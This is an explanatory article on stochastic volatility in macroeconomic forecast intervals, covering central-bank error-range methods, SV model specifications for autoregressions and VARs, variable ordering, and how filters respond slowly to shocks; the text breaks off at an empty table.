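# Stochastic volatility in macroeconomic forecasting and its delayed response to shocks

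## Why forecast intervals need a variance that changes

Stochastic volatility (SV) is a statistical method for estimating how large forecast errors are likely to be when their typical size changes over time. Macroeconomists use it to put intervals around predictions of output growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Volatility here means the standard deviation of a model's one-period forecast error, and the variance is its square. An SV model treats the variance as a hidden quantity that drifts from quarter to quarter and estimates it from the errors.

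A common complaint about stochastic volatility (SV) is that it reacts late to sudden shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis or the 2020 pandemic. Critics may mean that the forecast intervals missed the first large error, widened too slowly afterwards, or stayed wide after the shock had passed. These problems have different remedies, and all three also occur with the simpler methods that most central banks use, which hold the variance constant or average it over a window of past years.

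### One forecast, one width

In June 2026, the median projection of US Federal Reserve policymakers was that real gross domestic product (GDP) would grow 2.2 percent that year. The Federal Reserve (2026) also published an error range of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, which gives an interval from 0.5 to 3.9 percent. The 1.7 is a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error of past forecasts. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, 68 percent of outcomes fall within one RMSE of the forecast, which the Federal Reserve rounds to about 70 percent.

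Suppose a forecaster had used this same forecast and interval width for every year from 2016 to 2020. Growth in the first four years was 2.1, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021). The errors would have been −0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points, with an RMSE of 0.3, so the interval would have been more than five times as wide as those years required. This RMSE may understate the true volatility, because four years is a very small sample and 2.2 happens to be close to their average. But even if the true volatility had been 0.9, the interval would have been almost twice as wide as necessary.

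In 2020, GDP shrank by 2.4 percent, which was 4.6 points below the forecast. The shortfall was 2.7 times the interval's half-width. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7 points implies a shortfall of that size about once in 300 years.

Revising the central forecast does not fix an interval that is too narrow. By June 2020 policymakers knew about the pandemic and had moved their median projection for the year a long way in the right direction, to −6.5 percent (Federal Reserve, 2020). A band of 1.7 points on either side, a width suited to ordinary years, would have run from −8.2 to −4.8 percent. The outcome was well above that band, and above even the most optimistic individual projection, −4.2 percent.

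### How to score an interval or a distribution

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A density forecast gives a probability distribution for the outcome. For example, if the forecast for GDP growth is a normal distribution with mean 2.2 and standard deviation 1.7, the chance that GDP shrinks is about 10 percent. The 68 percent interval alone does not give this probability.

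The simplest check on forecast intervals is the coverage rate, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. If 14 of 20 outcomes lie inside 68 percent intervals, coverage is 70 percent, close to the intended 68 percent. But 20 outcomes are weak evidence, because the standard error of that coverage rate is about 10 percentage points even when the errors are independent.

A worse defect of coverage here is that it can look right on average while the intervals are wrong in every period. Suppose volatility is 1 point in half of all quarters and 3 points in the other half. A fixed interval of plus or minus 1.75 points then covers 92 percent of outcomes in the calm quarters and 44 percent in the turbulent ones, and the average equals the interval's stated coverage of 68 percent.

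Forecasters therefore also use scores that grade each density forecast against its own outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1(x ≥ y) equals one for every x at or above the outcome and zero below it. The score adds up the squared gap between the forecast distribution and a step located at what actually happened. It comes in the units of the forecast, and lower is better. For a forecast with no spread at all it reduces to the absolute error.

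The log predictive score is

LPS = log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Higher is better. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s it equals −½ log(2πs²) − (y − m)²/(2s²), so the penalty grows with the square of the error measured in standard deviations.

The table shows both scores for three normal forecasts, all centred on 2.2 percent, given actual growth of 2.5 percent in 2018 and −2.4 percent in 2020.

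| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS, outcome 2.5 | CRPS, outcome −2.4 | Log score, outcome 2.5 | Log score, outcome −2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 4.32 | −0.41 | −42.55 |
| 1.7 | 0.42 | 3.64 | −1.47 | −5.11 |
| 4.0 | 0.94 | 2.84 | −2.31 | −2.97 |

Under both CRPS and the log score, the narrow forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, does better in the calm year, and the wide one, with a standard deviation of 1.7, does better in the crisis. But the log score gives the crisis far more weight. The narrow forecast needs about three calm years like 2018 to offset its 2020 loss relative to the wide one under CRPS, and about 35 under the log score. A single quarter can therefore decide a comparison of models under the log score, and any ranking that includes 2020 depends heavily on the choice of score.

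### Where the errors come from

Many macroeconomic forecasts come from autoregressions, which predict a variable from its own past values. The simplest version is

y(t) = c + b·y(t−1) + e(t)

With c = 1 and b = 0.5, growth of 3 percent this quarter gives a forecast of 2.5 percent for next quarter, and e is the forecast error. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several variables at once, with an equation for each that contains past values of all the variables.

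The textbook version assumes that e has the same variance in every period and estimates that variance by averaging the squared errors over the whole sample. A mistake in this estimate affects the forecast variance at every horizon. In the equation above, the forecast error two quarters ahead is e(t+2) + b·e(t+1), and its variance is (1 + b²) times the one-quarter variance. If the estimated one-quarter volatility is half of what it should be, so is the estimated two-quarter volatility.

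### The Great Moderation and its interruption

A constant variance fits the American record badly. Output and inflation in the United States became much steadier from the mid-1980s, a change known as the Great Moderation. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) cites earlier work by Tulip on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which found that the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for real GDP growth was roughly 40 percent smaller after 1984 than before. The RMSE for the GDP deflator, a broad price index, fell by between a half and two-thirds.

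A forecaster who kept using the earlier errors for GDP would have published intervals about two-thirds too wide. If the errors were normally distributed, a nominal 68 percent interval would then have contained about 90 percent of outcomes.

By contrast, the financial crisis of 2007–2009 made some forecast errors larger. Reifschneider and Tulip found that errors for GDP growth and unemployment were substantially larger over 1996–2015 than over 1988–2007. Their estimates for inflation hardly changed, so applying the same adjustment to every variable would not have worked.

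The variance of forecast errors keeps rising and falling, so forecasters cannot justify treating it as constant by discarding data from before volatility fell around 1984, or from before any other date. *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors* (Clark, McCracken and Mertens, 2018) examines errors from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey with a record going back to the late 1960s. Error variances fell with the Great Moderation, but they also tended to rise temporarily in each recession, most sharply in that of 2007–2009.

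### What central banks do instead

Central banks know that forecast accuracy changes, and most of those that publish intervals respond by choosing which past errors to count. The Federal Reserve's procedure, as Reifschneider and Tulip describe it, draws on six sources: the policymakers' own projections, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the Administration, and two private surveys. The Federal Reserve computes each source's RMSE over the past 20 years, separately for each forecast horizon and quarter of publication. It then averages across the sources, whose RMSEs typically differ by only one or two tenths of a point. The window moves forward by a year once a new calendar year of data is complete.

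Leaving out a model of the variance was deliberate. Reifschneider and Tulip think the main purpose of the ranges is to show the public that the outlook is quite uncertain, and for that purpose a complicated method may lose more in clarity than it gains in precision. Past errors also have the advantage of showing how forecasters performed at the time, whereas simulations come from a model designed with hindsight.

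The Federal Reserve also asks its policymakers whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to its average over the past 20 years. In every round from October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority judged the outlook for growth and unemployment to be materially more uncertain than the historical errors implied. Their answers were useful and came early, but a reader can't tell from "higher" how much to widen the band.

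The procedure's average coverage has been reasonably good. Reifschneider and Tulip found that, among projections issued from late 2007 onwards, the bands contained 72 percent of outcomes for GDP growth, 78 percent for unemployment and 75 percent for inflation. These figures are probably indistinguishable from 70 percent because the errors overlap so much. They also average over crisis and recovery, so the intervals could be wrong in both periods even if the average is correct.

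The Federal Reserve was still using this method in 2026. It based the ranges it published that July on errors from 2006 to 2025, and those in its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) on errors from 2005 to 2024. Eleven of the twelve published ranges are the same in both years. The other, for consumer prices one year ahead, fell from 1.7 to 1.6 points. The format may not last, because in June 2026, as the journalist Ann Saphir reported, the Federal Reserve's chair, Warsh, declined to submit projections and announced a review of the bank's communications. The Federal Reserve (2026) still released new projections in September.

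As of 2018, according to Clark and colleagues, the Bank of England drew on forecast accuracy over the previous 10 years and the Reserve Bank of Australia on errors since 1993. A window with a fixed start grows every year, so each new error counts for less than the one before.

In its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2019), the European Central Bank sets the full width of a range at twice the average absolute error, after a correction for exceptional events. If errors are normally distributed, such a range covers a little under 60 percent of outcomes, so it is not directly comparable with the American one. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, the correction drops errors larger than two standard deviations. This stops a crisis from inflating the ranges for years afterwards, but it also stops the largest errors from widening them during the crisis.

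### The arithmetic of a rolling window

Twenty years of quarterly forecasts give 80 errors. Let 79 of them have a typical size of 1, and let the latest have a size of 4. The RMSE becomes

√[(79 + 4²)/80] = √1.1875 ≈ 1.09

When an interval's width is based on the RMSE of 80 quarterly errors, one error four times the normal size widens it by 9 percent. This does little harm if the error was a fluke. But if it marks the start of a period in which volatility is four times its normal level, the interval needs to be four times as wide. After a full year of errors of that size, the RMSE has risen from 1 to only √[(76 + 4 × 16)/80], or about 1.32, and a nominal 68 percent interval covers about 26 percent of outcomes.

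When calm returns, the interval goes from too narrow to about a third too wide, covering 81 percent of outcomes, because the four large errors remain in the window at full weight. It stays too wide for nearly 20 years. Then the crisis quarters drop out of the window one after another, and the interval narrows again over a single year, although nothing has happened in the economy to justify it.

Even with a 20-year window, one quarter with an error ten times the normal size raises the RMSE by 50 percent, and the effect lasts until that quarter drops out of the window.

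The Federal Reserve's window holds one error per year for each horizon and source, so a single bad year has a weight of one in 20. If the practice continues, errors for 2008 will leave the calculation in 2029 and those for 2020 in 2041. Until then, the ranges reflect an assumption about how often such years occur. Reifschneider and Tulip note that their estimates treat a crisis like that of 2007–2009 as a once-in-20-years event. If such crises are rarer, the ranges overstate uncertainty.

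A shorter window responds faster but makes the RMSE noisier. With eight quarters, one error of size 4 raises the RMSE by 70 percent and drops out after two years. But an RMSE computed from eight independent normal errors has a standard error of about 25 percent, against 8 percent for 80 errors, so the intervals would constantly widen and narrow even if true volatility never moved. A window of any length also contains only past errors, so the intervals cannot widen in response to a shock until the first large error arrives.

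A model of the variance can give recent errors more weight without discarding the older ones. GARCH models do this with a fixed formula, while stochastic volatility (SV) models infer a hidden variance. Clark and colleagues found that an SV model produced more accurate density forecasts for the Survey of Professional Forecasters than rolling windows.

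## How stochastic volatility is added to a forecasting model

### A hidden variance for one variable

An SV model keeps the forecasting equation of an autoregression and changes only the assumption about its error:

y(t) = c + b·y(t−1) + e(t)

e(t) = √λ(t) · z(t)

log λ(t) = log λ(t−1) + v(t)

Here z(t) is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and v(t) is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance φ. The variance of the forecast error in quarter t is λ(t), and its square root is the volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, use these equations with two past values for GDP growth and four for the other variables.

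The first equation produces the central forecast. In the second, each forecast error is that quarter's volatility multiplied by a random draw, z. The forecaster sees only the resulting error, so an error of 3 points could come from an ordinary draw in a turbulent quarter (volatility 3, z = 1) or an extreme draw in a calm one (volatility 1, z = 3).

The third equation lets the log of the variance drift as a random walk. Using the log keeps the variance positive, whereas a random walk in the variance itself would eventually fall below zero. It also makes the steps proportional. A step of 0.2 in the log raises the variance by 22 percent whether volatility is 0.5 or 5, while a step of fixed size in the variance would be very large in a calm decade and barely noticeable in a crisis.

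How far volatility can move depends on φ, the variance of the volatility innovations. If φ is 0.04, a typical quarterly step in log variance is 0.2, which changes volatility by about 10 percent. These steps accumulate, so after five years the 68 percent range for volatility is 0.64 to 1.56 times its present level. But for volatility to double within a single quarter, log variance would have to rise by 1.39, a step of nearly seven standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model with this φ.

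A random walk has no normal level to return to. The stationary version of the model adds one:

log λ(t) = μ + ρ·[log λ(t−1) − μ] + v(t)

with ρ between zero and one. Log variance now drifts back towards μ, closing half the gap in about seven quarters if ρ is 0.9, three if it is 0.8 and one if it is 0.5. Clark and Ravazzolo tried these three values, all but fixing them in advance because macroeconomic series are probably too short to estimate ρ reliably.

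The choice between random-walk and stationary volatility matters most at long horizons. If volatility is high when the forecast is made, the random-walk version keeps it high, on average, for the whole forecast, so the two-year interval is very wide. In the stationary version, volatility subsides over the forecast. Clark and Ravazzolo found that the stationary version improved longer-horizon density forecasts of US unemployment and interest rates in a sample that included the 2007–2009 recession.

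### Simulating a density forecast

No simple formula gives the distribution of growth several quarters ahead when the variance is itself uncertain, so forecasters simulate it. Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, set out the procedure for a larger model. For the one-variable model it has four steps:

1. Draw one set of parameters (c, b and φ) together with a current log variance. Bayesian estimation supplies thousands of such sets, each of them plausible given the data.
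2. Draw v for each future quarter and add the draws to the current log variance one after another. The result is one possible volatility path.
3. Draw z for each future quarter and multiply it by that quarter's volatility to get the errors.
4. Run the forecasting equation forward, using each quarter's simulated value to produce the next.

For example, let c = 1 and b = 0.5, with growth of 3 percent and a variance of 1 in the latest quarter. In the first forecast quarter, a draw of v = 0.3 raises volatility from 1 to 1.16, z = −0.8 gives an error of −0.93, and growth is 1 + 1.5 − 0.93 = 1.57 percent. In the second forecast quarter, v = −0.1 lowers volatility to 1.11, z = 0.5 gives an error of 0.55, and growth is 1 + 0.79 + 0.55 = 2.34 percent.

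Diebold and colleagues generated 20,000 simulated paths for each forecast. The simulated values for a given quarter form its density forecast, and their 16th and 84th percentiles bound a 68 percent interval.

### Why the tails are fat

Each simulated error is drawn from a normal distribution, but the widths of these distributions vary, so the errors taken together are not normally distributed. Suppose next quarter's volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The average variance is 2.5, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.58. Under a normal distribution with that standard deviation, 0.27 percent of outcomes fall more than three standard deviations from the centre. Under the mixture, 0.89 percent do, nearly all of them when volatility is 2. Outcomes more than four standard deviations from the centre are about 12 times as likely under the mixture. The mixture also has more outcomes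 close to the centre, with 73 percent within one standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for the normal distribution.

Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of its variance, measures this. It equals 3 for any normal distribution. Since z is independent of λ and its fourth power averages 3, the kurtosis of e is

3 · E[λ²] / (E[λ])²

which exceeds 3 whenever λ is uncertain. If log λ is normal with variance s², the expression becomes 3·exp(s²).

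This formula also shows that the fat tails give little protection against a first large error. If the forecaster knew the current variance exactly and φ were 0.04, s² would be 0.04 one quarter ahead and the kurtosis only 3.12. The probability of an error more than four times current volatility would be about 1 in 6,000, compared with 1 in 16,000 under a normal distribution. Uncertainty about the current variance fattens the tails more. If it adds 0.25 to s², the kurtosis is 4.0 for next quarter's error and 5.3 for the error eight quarters ahead.

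### Separate volatilities for separate causes

Some models split the forecast error into parts with different economic meanings and give each part its own volatility. Stock and Watson's 2007 model of inflation has two:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + shock(t)

The noise lasts one quarter, while a shock to the trend is permanent. The log variances of the noise and the trend shock each follow a random walk. Trend shocks accumulate, so the forecast interval widens quickly with the horizon when their volatility is high. When noise dominates, the interval is almost as wide for next quarter as for two years ahead.

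Here the volatilities also affect the central forecast. If the trend and the noise had equal and constant volatilities, the best forecast would move by 62 percent of each inflation surprise, because a large part of the surprise would probably last. If the trend's volatility were a fifth of the noise's, the forecast would move by only 18 percent of the surprise.

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive their forecasts from equations for the behaviour of households, firms and the central bank. In Diebold and colleagues' version, the forecast errors come from shocks to monetary policy, technology, government spending and the central bank's inflation target. The first three have stochastic volatility. When monetary policy shocks become more volatile, the forecast intervals for interest rates, growth and inflation all widen, in proportions determined by the model's economic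 equations.

Economists usually solve DSGE models by replacing the equations with linear approximations, which removes stochastic volatility. In 2008, Justiniano and Primiceri proposed keeping the linear solution but letting the variances of the shocks change over time. For any given volatility path, the model is then linear with normal errors, which keeps estimation manageable. The drawback is that volatility affects only the size of the shocks, so households in the model do not save more when the outlook becomes more uncertain.

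Assumptions about φ can be very strong in these models. In the random-walk version of their model, Diebold and colleagues chose a prior (the distribution assigned to a parameter before seeing the data) under which φ was tiny. It implied a 90 percent probability that a shock's volatility in 2011 would be between 18 percent below and 22 percent above its 1964 level. The roughly 40 percent fall in the Federal Reserve staff's GDP forecast errors after 1984 would be far outside that range. The stationary version of Diebold and colleagues' model allowed much more movement, from half the normal level to twice that level.

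### Several variables at once

The errors of a VAR do not come with economic labels, and they are correlated. When growth falls short of its forecast, unemployment usually exceeds its own. The model therefore needs a covariance matrix that changes over time and is always valid, meaning that it never implies a negative variance for any combination of the variables. Cogley and Sargent's solution, published in 2005, was to link the errors in a chain. With two variables,

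e₁(t) = √λ₁(t) · z₁(t)

e₂(t) = a·e₁(t) + √λ₂(t) · z₂(t)

and the error of a third variable would depend on both e₁ and e₂. In matrix form the covariance matrix is

Σ(t) = A⁻¹ Λ(t) (A⁻¹)′

where A is triangular, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, and Λ(t) is diagonal and contains the λs. Each log λ follows its own random walk. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, combined this structure with constant forecasting coefficients, whereas Cogley and Sargent had let the coefficients drift as well.

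Suppose growth comes first with a volatility of 2, a is −0.1, and the part of the unemployment error unrelated to growth has a volatility of 0.2. Unemployment's volatility is then √(0.01 × 4 + 0.04), or 0.28. If growth's volatility doubles, unemployment's rises to 0.45 and the correlation between the two errors strengthens from −0.71 to −0.89, although a has not changed. In Primiceri's 2005 model, the elements of A also follow random walks, so the link between the errors can itself weaken or reverse.

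The triangular model has one volatility for each variable. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino proposed a much simpler alternative in 2016, in which a single volatility scales the whole matrix:

Σ(t) = λ(t)·Σ

When volatilities were estimated separately for 14 US series, one common component explained about 66 percent of their variation. Assuming a single common volatility is still restrictive, because it keeps correlations fixed and widens every forecast interval by the same proportion. After the financial crisis, a common volatility would have widened the inflation interval along with the others, although Reifschneider and Tulip found little change in inflation errors.

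The main advantage of common volatility is speed. Chan (2023) explains in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* that the computing time for n variables grows roughly with n³ for common volatility and n⁴ for the triangular model. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the time by about 8 for common volatility and 16 for the triangular model.

Factor stochastic volatility is a compromise between these two. Each error is a weighted sum of a few common factors plus a part of its own:

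e(t) = L·f(t) + u(t)

Every factor in f and every element of u has its own volatility, while L is a fixed matrix of weights. All correlation between the errors comes from the factors. An unrestricted covariance matrix for 30 variables has 465 separate elements, but one built from three factors needs only 123 numbers. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, let a few factors drive the forecasting coefficients as well as the volatilities. They report that their model forecasts better than one in which every parameter follows its own random walk.

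### How the specifications compare in large VARs

Chan (2021), in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, fitted all three types to US quarterly data from 1959 to 2019 and compared them by log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability density that a model and its prior gave to the whole dataset. Higher values are better, and the measure penalises flexibility that the data do not require. The factor results in the table use the best number of factors for each size of VAR, which was 1, 4 and 10.

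| Variables in the VAR | Constant variance | Common volatility | Triangular | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2,583 | −2,410 | −2,315 | −2,318 |
| 15 | −6,919 | −6,618 | −6,443 | −6,454 |
| 30 | −12,783 | −12,024 | −11,382 | −11,567 |

The triangular model ranks first at every VAR size, and the factor model is close behind except in the largest VAR. The gap between the constant-volatility and common-volatility models is at least 173 log points, which is overwhelming evidence against a constant variance.

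The ranking of the three SV models is less certain because they did not all use the same prior for the forecasting coefficients. A VAR with 15 variables and four lags has 915 coefficients to estimate from about 240 quarters, so the prior has to pull most of them towards zero. It helps to pull the coefficients on other variables' lags harder than those on a variable's own lags. The triangular and factor models allow this, but the method that makes the common volatility model fast to estimate does not.

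When Chan removed this feature from the 15-variable models, the triangular model's score fell to −6,620 and the factor model's to −6,658, so both lost their advantage over the common volatility model, which scored −6,618. For these data, including some form of stochastic volatility mattered a great deal, but the choice of prior mattered much more than having many separate volatilities.

Out-of-sample forecasts from 1975 onwards also gave a mixed ranking. One quarter ahead, the triangular and factor models had better log predictive scores than common volatility at every VAR size. Four quarters ahead, common volatility scored best with 15 and 30 variables. In the 30-variable VAR, its total score was −10,030, compared with −11,348 for the factor model and −11,739 for the triangular model.

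### Why the order of the variables matters

In the triangular model, the forecaster has to choose an order for the variables. The order matters because the forecaster also has to put a prior on the elements of A, and the same prior affects variables differently depending on their position. If the variances and links were known, the order would not matter, since any covariance matrix can be written in triangular form for any order.

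Chan, Koop and Yu (2021), in *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, show how much the prior variance of a variable's error can depend on the variable's position in the model. Suppose every λ equals 1, and every link between errors has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The first variable's error then has a variance of 1. The variance of each later error is 1 plus the sum of the variances before it, which gives 2 for the second variable and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the third. The variance doubles with each position, to 2^(i−1) for variable i, and reaches 524,288 for the twentieth. Estimating the model on data removes much of this difference, but not all of it. Position also affects the shape of the distribution, because a random link multiplied by a normal error gives fat tails to every variable after the first.

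In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Ordering in Multivariate Stochastic Volatility Models*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2021) tested how much the order of the variables matters. They ran Primiceri's model with all 24 orders of four US variables (output growth, inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate and unemployment) and made forecasts at 120 quarterly dates from 1987 to 2016. The central forecasts hardly differed. The root mean squared error for growth one quarter ahead was between 2.49 and 2.58 points in every order.

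The intervals differed much more. The average length of the 70 percent interval for the Treasury bill rate ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 points, and its coverage rate from 72 to 86 percent. For unemployment, coverage ranged from 71 to 82 percent. No single order was best for all four variables. One quarter ahead, the best order for each variable put that variable first or second, and the worst put it third or last. The ranking of the orders also changed over time, so a forecaster could not have found a lasting best order by testing them once. With 20 variables there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to try.

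An order-invariant model gives the same forecasts whatever the order of its variables. A common volatility model is order-invariant. A factor model is order-invariant only if the weights in L have no triangular restrictions, as Chan notes in the 2023 review. The factor model in the 2021 comparison had such restrictions, so a different order might have changed its scores as well as the triangular model's.

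Chan and colleagues make the triangular model order-invariant by allowing A to be any invertible matrix. This would not work with constant variances, because two errors have only two variances and one covariance, and these three numbers cannot determine the four elements of A. When volatility changes, two periods give six numbers, which are enough to determine the four elements of A and the two changes in variance, provided that the volatilities did not change in the same proportion.

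Chan and colleagues tested the order-invariant model on 20 monthly US variables. Reversing the order of the variables in the triangular model cut its average log score for one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production from 2.07 to 1.52, although the root mean squared error stayed at 0.007. The order-invariant model scored 3.66, but part of that gain is probably unrelated to order. Its log variances revert to zero, which means a variance of 1, and the diagonal of A rescales them to suit each variable. The triangular model fixes that diagonal at one but otherwise has the same prior, which would pull the variance for industrial production towards a value thousands of times too large.

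Other solutions keep more of the original structure. Huber and Koop (2023), in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, start with a model in which each equation's error is the sum of two parts. One part has a constant covariance matrix and a prior that treats all variables alike, and the other is independent across equations and has stochastic volatility. This model is simple to estimate, but the error covariances between equations cannot change over time, so Huber and Koop then replace the first part with a more flexible one. Wu and Koop (2023), in *Estimating the ordering of variables in a VAR*, keep the triangular matrix and estimate the order of the variables from the data, which produced better forecasts than a fixed order.

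Order-invariant models do not necessarily forecast better than the triangular model. Arias and colleagues tried three of them on their four variables. One, which updates the whole covariance matrix by a single discounting rule, forecast worse than the triangular model under every ordering of the variables. The other two model the volatilities and the correlations separately, and performed about as well as the triangular model in its median ordering.

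## How the model infers a change in volatility, and why this takes time

Because volatility is hidden, the forecaster has to judge from each quarter's error, together with the earlier ones, whether it has changed.

Suppose volatility has only two possible values, 1 in calm quarters and 3 in turbulent ones, and the forecaster starts with a 10 percent probability that the current quarter is turbulent. An error of 3 points is 18 times as likely in a turbulent quarter as in a calm one, so after seeing one, the forecaster raises the probability of turbulence to 67 percent. The forecaster still gives calm a one-in-three chance, even though only about one in 370 calm quarters produces an error of 3 points or more.

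Small errors are much weaker evidence of calm than large errors are of turbulence. An error of exactly zero is the strongest evidence of calm, but it is only three times as likely in a calm quarter as in a turbulent one. If the forecaster starts with a 90 percent probability of turbulence, a perfect forecast lowers it only to 75 percent.

### A noisy measurement of the variance

Squaring the SV model's error, √λ(t) · z(t), and taking logs turns the product into a sum:

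log e(t)² = log λ(t) + log z(t)²

The first term on the right is the log variance, which the forecaster wants to estimate, and the second is noise with a mean of −1.27 and a variance of π²/2, or 4.93. Adding 1.27 to the log of the squared error therefore gives an unbiased but very imprecise measurement of log variance. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.2, so a one-standard-deviation error in a single measurement makes estimated volatility too high or too low by a factor of about three. If the volatility innovation variance φ is 0.04, the noise is 11 times as large as a typical quarterly step in log variance.

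*Multivariate Stochastic Variance Models* (Harvey, Ruiz and Shephard, 1994) combines these measurements with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate of a hidden quantity as each new measurement arrives. When log variance follows a random walk, the estimate is a weighted average of past log squared errors, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion for each quarter further back.

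No other linear estimate is more accurate, but linear estimates handle this noise poorly because the log of a number close to zero is a large negative number. A draw of z = 0.001 gives log z² = −13.8, while a draw of 4 gives only 2.8. An almost exactly correct forecast can therefore move the linear estimate further than a crisis does.

### Estimation by simulation

The usual remedy, from *Stochastic Volatility* (Kim, Shephard and Chib, 1997), is to approximate the distribution of log z² by a mixture of seven normal distributions, each with its own mean, variance and probability. An indicator for each quarter records which of the seven produced that quarter's noise. Once the indicators are fixed, the noise is normal with a known mean and variance, and the Kalman filter's assumptions hold.

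The seven variances range from 0.17, for the component covering the largest draws (centred on a z of about 2.1 in absolute value), to 5.8, for the component covering the smallest (centred on about 0.003). A large error therefore counts as a much more precise measurement of log variance than a tiny one.

Nobody knows the indicators, so forecasters simulate them along with everything else. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a method that draws each unknown in turn, given the latest draws of the others. After many rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of the unknowns given the data and the prior. For an autoregression with SV, one round has four steps:

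1. Draw the forecasting coefficients, given the volatility path. These determine the errors.
2. Draw the indicator for each quarter, given the errors and the volatility path.
3. Draw the whole path of log variance, given the errors and the indicators.
4. Draw φ, given the size of the steps in that path.

As Chan points out, the order matters, and the volatilities have to come immediately after the indicators.

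Earlier methods drew the volatility of one period at a time. Because volatility is closely tied to its value in neighboring periods, each draw could differ only slightly from the last, and the simulation took a very long time to cover the plausible paths. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on 946 daily changes in the sterling–dollar exchange rate, the one-at-a-time method needed about 40,000 rounds, compared with about 2,000 for the fastest version of their own method. Their method is still used in *srvar-toolkit* (2025), a Python package for VARs that combines random-walk log variances with the same seven-part mixture.

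MCMC has to start again whenever a new quarter of data arrives. A particle filter avoids this by carrying forward a large set of possible values for current volatility. Each quarter it moves every value by a random step, then keeps more of the values under which the new error was likely. Kim and colleagues used 2,500 values, and found that fewer than 1,000 gave biased results. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) applies a more elaborate sequential method to VARs. These algorithms save computing time, but how fast the estimate responds to a shock still depends on the model, mostly on φ.

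### How much of a surprise reaches the estimate

The Kalman filter gives a simple formula for the speed. Let V be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about log variance just before the quarter's error arrives, and let R be the variance of the measurement noise. The filter moves the estimate by a fraction

G = V / (V + R)

of the gap between the new measurement and the prediction. This fraction is the gain. The measurement reduces the uncertainty from V to VR/(V + R), and the volatility innovation in the next quarter adds φ back. After enough quarters the reduction and the addition cancel out, so that

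V = VR/(V + R) + φ

which gives

V = ½·[φ + √(φ² + 4φR)]

With φ = 0.04 and R = 4.93, V is 0.465 and the gain is 0.086. If log variance rises and stays at its new level, on average the estimate closes 8.6 percent of the remaining gap each quarter. Half of the gap remains after log 0.5 / log(1 − 0.086) = 7.7 quarters, nearly two years.

This overstates the delay, because the linear filter wastes information. The log density of an error, as a function of log variance h, is

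−½h − ½·e²·exp(−h)

plus a constant. The curvature of this function measures how much the error reveals about h. It is ½·e²·exp(−h), and its average is ½ because e² averages exp(h). One error is therefore worth as much as a normal measurement with a noise variance of 2, not 4.93. Putting R = 2 into the formulas gives V = 0.304, a gain of 0.132 and a half-life of 4.9 quarters.

The table repeats both calculations for other values of φ.

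| φ | Typical quarterly change in volatility | Linear gain | Linear half-life, quarters | Exact-likelihood gain | Exact-likelihood half-life, quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.044 | 15.4 | 0.068 | 9.8 |
| 0.04 | 11% | 0.086 | 7.7 | 0.132 | 4.9 |
| 0.16 | 22% | 0.165 | 3.9 | 0.246 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 65% | 0.360 | 1.6 | 0.500 | 1.0 |

For small φ the gain is roughly √(φ/R), so quadrupling φ only about halves the half-life. With the exact likelihood, a half-life of one quarter requires φ = 1, which implies that volatility typically rises by 65 percent or falls by 39 percent each quarter.

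A high gain also makes the estimate noisier. Even if true volatility were constant, a filter with a gain of 0.132 would typically estimate it about 20 percent too high or too low. With a gain of 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by a factor of 1.5. Lange (2020), in *Bellman filtering for state-space models*, proves a general result with the same trade-off, in which a filter that moves quickly towards a distant target ends up fluctuating more widely around it.

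### The response to one very large error

The gain of 0.132 is a good guide only when the error is not far from its usual size. For a crisis, the calculation needs the whole likelihood. Lange (2024), in *Short and simple introduction to Bellman filtering and smoothing*, describes a filter that does this by choosing the most probable value of the hidden quantity, the posterior mode. For log variance, with a predicted value m, it maximises

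−½h − ½·e²·exp(−h) − (h − m)²/(2V)

The last term is a penalty for moving away from the prediction, and it weakens as V grows. If the error is k times the predicted volatility and x is the change in log variance, the maximum satisfies

x = (V/2)·[k²·exp(−x) − 1]

Estimated volatility then changes by a factor of exp(x/2). The table uses V = 0.30, the steady-state value for φ = 0.04, and adds the linear filter for comparison.

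| Size of the error, in predicted standard deviations | Change in estimated volatility, linear filter | Change in estimated volatility, posterior mode |
|---|---|---|
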